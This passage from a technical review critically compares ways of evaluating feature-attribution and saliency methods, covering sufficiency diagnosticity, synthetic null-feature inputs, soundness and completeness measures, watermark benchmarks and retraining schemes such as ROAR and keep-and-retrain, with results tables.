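| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
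| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Sufficiency rated the real scores higher on 70.4% to 79.3% of the texts, depending on the dataset, so it failed on about a quarter of them. Its lead over the third measure in the table is within sampling error, so its main advantage over that measure is speed. The last measure falls far below the 50% expected by chance because removing one word seldom changes the label, so most pairs are tied, and ties count as failures.

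A measure that is right on 75% of texts gives weak evidence about a single map but much stronger evidence about a method tested over many texts. If a method has a 0.75 probability of beating random scores on each text, independently across texts, it beats them on a majority of 25 texts more than 99% of the time.

The percentages depend on the assumption that the real scores are better than the random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if the chance of a pair violating this assumption is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true one. They argue that ε is small but don't measure it. If it were 0.2, the true diagnosticity of sufficiency, measured at 73.6%, could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%. The assumption is open to doubt, since Hooker and colleagues found plain gradients and Integrated Gradients no better than random in their retraining test, and two thirds of the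 real scores here were gradient-based. The other third came from methods that hide words, which may favour the sufficiency test.

Telling real scores from random ones is also easier than ranking two real methods. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME ranked last of four methods on sufficiency but first on the share of words needed to change the label. Comparing the methods with random scores can't show which ranking is right.

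*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some attention layers removed, uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness because of this result. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) accepts the result but objects that the shortened texts are unfamiliar to the model. The comparison with random scores doesn't answer that objection, because keeping random words also gives the model an unfamiliar text.

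### Inputs made from the network itself

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built inputs for which they knew what each part contributed. The procedure for a feature that should receive no score is:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels of one patch, with the network's weights fixed, until the network recognises class a.
3. Generate a second patch for another class, b, and penalise any change that it causes in the output for a, whether or not the first patch is present.

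A map that explains class a should assign a score of zero to the second patch, the null feature. The construction is approximate, because removing a patch that should not matter still changed the output by about 7% on average.

They built three other kinds of input the same way. The first has a patch for each of two classes, and the map should move from one patch to the other when the tester changes the class. The second has a single patch that affects only class a, so the maps for a and b should differ. In the third, either of two patches alone gives the same output as both together, as in the max model, so the map should mark both equally.

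The table lists average scores, rounded to two decimals. Lower is better except in the last column, which gives the correlation between the scores of two equally good patches. IBA adds noise inside the network and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction. FullGrad combines gradients from all the network's layers.

| Method | Null feature | Two classes, two patches | Two classes, one patch | Either patch is enough (higher is better) |
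|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| IBA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.76 | −0.68 |

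FullGrad and DeepSHAP did worst on the null feature. The paper defines the null-feature score as the null patch's share of all attribution, but a score of 1.00 would then mean that the contributing patch got none, so the scores may instead compare the two patches. Exact Shapley values always give a null feature zero attribution, but DeepSHAP's approximation loses this guarantee.

Khakzar and colleagues conclude that only Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbations (the smallest-mask method of Fong and colleagues) avoid null features and respond to the class. Their results with one patch fully support this only for Grad-CAM. When the image contained evidence only for class a, extremal perturbations marked the same patch for class b.

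Extremal perturbations also did worst when either patch alone was enough, because a search for the smallest sufficient region keeps only one of them. Guided Backpropagation did best on this test, but it also gave high scores to null features. A method that marks everything will mark both patches equally, so Khakzar and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these results.

An ordinary sufficiency test could not detect the null-feature error. If a map marks both the contributing patch and the null patch, the tester keeps both, and the class score stays high because the null patch doesn't change it. An insertion curve would show the error only if the map ranked the null patch above the contributing one, which would delay the rise in the class score.

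The inputs are patches on noise, which look nothing like photographs. Khakzar and colleagues reply that a saliency method should be right for any input. That is a fair demand, but the methods may rank differently on photographs.

### Wrongly marked and missed features

In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separately score the two ways a map can be wrong. Soundness is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that lies in the marked features. Gupta and colleagues define both terms differently.

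Suppose a model computes 3a + 2b and ignores a third input, d. All the inputs are 1, and a carries 3 units of information and b carries 2.

| Scores for a, b, d | Soundness | Completeness | Output with only the marked features kept (full output is 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 8, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

In this example, a sufficiency test that keeps every marked feature follows completeness and ignores soundness, so the last map passes.

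For real networks, Li and colleagues estimate soundness with a procedure that resembles an insertion test. They add features in batches, from the highest score down, and record the model's accuracy over the dataset after each batch. If a batch doesn't raise the accuracy, they class it as non-predictive. They stop at a chosen accuracy and divide the attribution of the predictive batches by that of all the batches added. For example, if three batches hold 40, 30 and 20 units of attribution and the accuracy after each is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the middle batch is non-predictive and soundness is 60/90, or 0.67. Every map is scored at the same accuracy, so a lower soundness means that a larger share of the map's attribution went to non-predictive batches.

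The proof behind this procedure treats two sets of features with equal accuracy as carrying equal information, which doesn't follow from the paper's stated assumption. In the max model, a map that scores x1 and x2 equally marks only features the model uses, so its soundness should be 1. But x1 alone gives the full output, so the formula treats x2 as contributing nothing and returns 0.5. The procedure stops before accuracy levels off, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Features that work only in combination cause a similar error, which Li and colleagues acknowledge and try to limit by adding features in batches.

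Their completeness procedure is a necessity test. It removes every feature that scores above a threshold and measures the drop in accuracy. MoRF instead removes a fixed share of the features, highest-scoring first, whether or not their scores pass a threshold.

They validated both measures on artificial data with 200 inputs, where the label depends on the sign of the inputs' sum. A linear model computes this exactly, so the true map is known. They altered the map 1,000 times by adding attribution to non-predictive features and 1,000 times by deleting attribution. They report that the measures responded as expected, but their sentence on completeness reverses the predicted effects of the two alterations, probably by mistake. The test is also easy, because when contributions add up, restoring features in order of their true contributions gives the highest possible insertion curve, so even an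 ordinary insertion test ranks the true order first. Models whose features interact would be a harder test.

On VGG16 and ImageNet, they altered real maps in a way that changed the scores but barely changed the order of the pixels. The gap between the resulting curves was 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, compared with 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD, Rong and colleagues' procedure. This shows that the new measures respond to the size of the scores, but it doesn't show that they respond correctly, because the true map for VGG16 is unknown.

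Among real methods, extremal perturbations did especially well on completeness, and IBA and Grad-CAM on soundness. The completeness result seems to conflict with Khakzar and colleagues' finding that extremal perturbations mark only one of two equally good patches. Photographs may contain fewer such duplicates, or a smooth mask may cover a lot of the picture, so that removing the covered area does more damage.

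Researchers can also add to the training data a feature that reveals the class, such as a watermark, so that they know what a saliency map should highlight. Li and colleagues show that a method can easily exploit this. They built one saliency method for square watermarks and another for stripes. Each scored above 0.9 on the kind of watermark it was built for and 0.6 or less on the other. Under ROAD, the method for squares was the best of four on pictures with square watermarks and the worst on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

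### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in words. It edits a language model to create pairs in which one explanation is faithful and the other isn't. If the model labels "Rihanna is a researcher" false because it encodes that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful. These pairs are a stronger comparison than random scores because the edit controls why the model gives its answer.

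*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting in which a text classifier should have learned no link between the class and any word or position. A saliency method that keeps favouring certain words or positions is then wrong, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness should give it poor scores. The paper expects them to struggle, since the model relies on no particular signal. Random tokens had a nearly perfect sufficiency on ERASER's BoolQ dataset for a similar reason. (The paper's wording swaps the two measures, but its formulas match those of ERASER.)

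Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR rates well-founded methods below random ones because of pixels with negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these stay in the image, and they can still carry evidence for the class. Suppose the logits for "kite" and a rival class are 2 and 0, and a feature adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Both logits become 3, and the probability of "kite" falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The feature rightly gets a negative score, but a network retrained on what ROAR leaves behind can learn to recognise kites from it.

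They propose keep-and-retrain instead. The fastest version retrains only the network's last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the time the full procedure does and keeps the test closer to the original model. With 90% of the pixels removed, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored below random under ROAR on three small datasets, while Integrated Gradients ranked first in every version that kept the top pixels.

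The ImageNet test measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-scored pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A larger area is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

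Cai and colleagues had no known feature contributions to check their measure against. They trust it on the small datasets because it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as theory leads them to expect. But when Integrated Gradients does little better than random on Swin-T, they blame the method. One of their explanations is that effects can cancel along its path from the baseline. For (x1 − x2)² with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, it gives both inputs a score of 0, although changing either one alone changes the output. This weakness is real, but they accept the measure when it agrees with theory and blame the saliency method when it doesn't. Integrated Gradients may also score higher because it uses a baseline, as the test does. Running the same benchmark on a model with known contributions would show whether the measure or the method is at fault.
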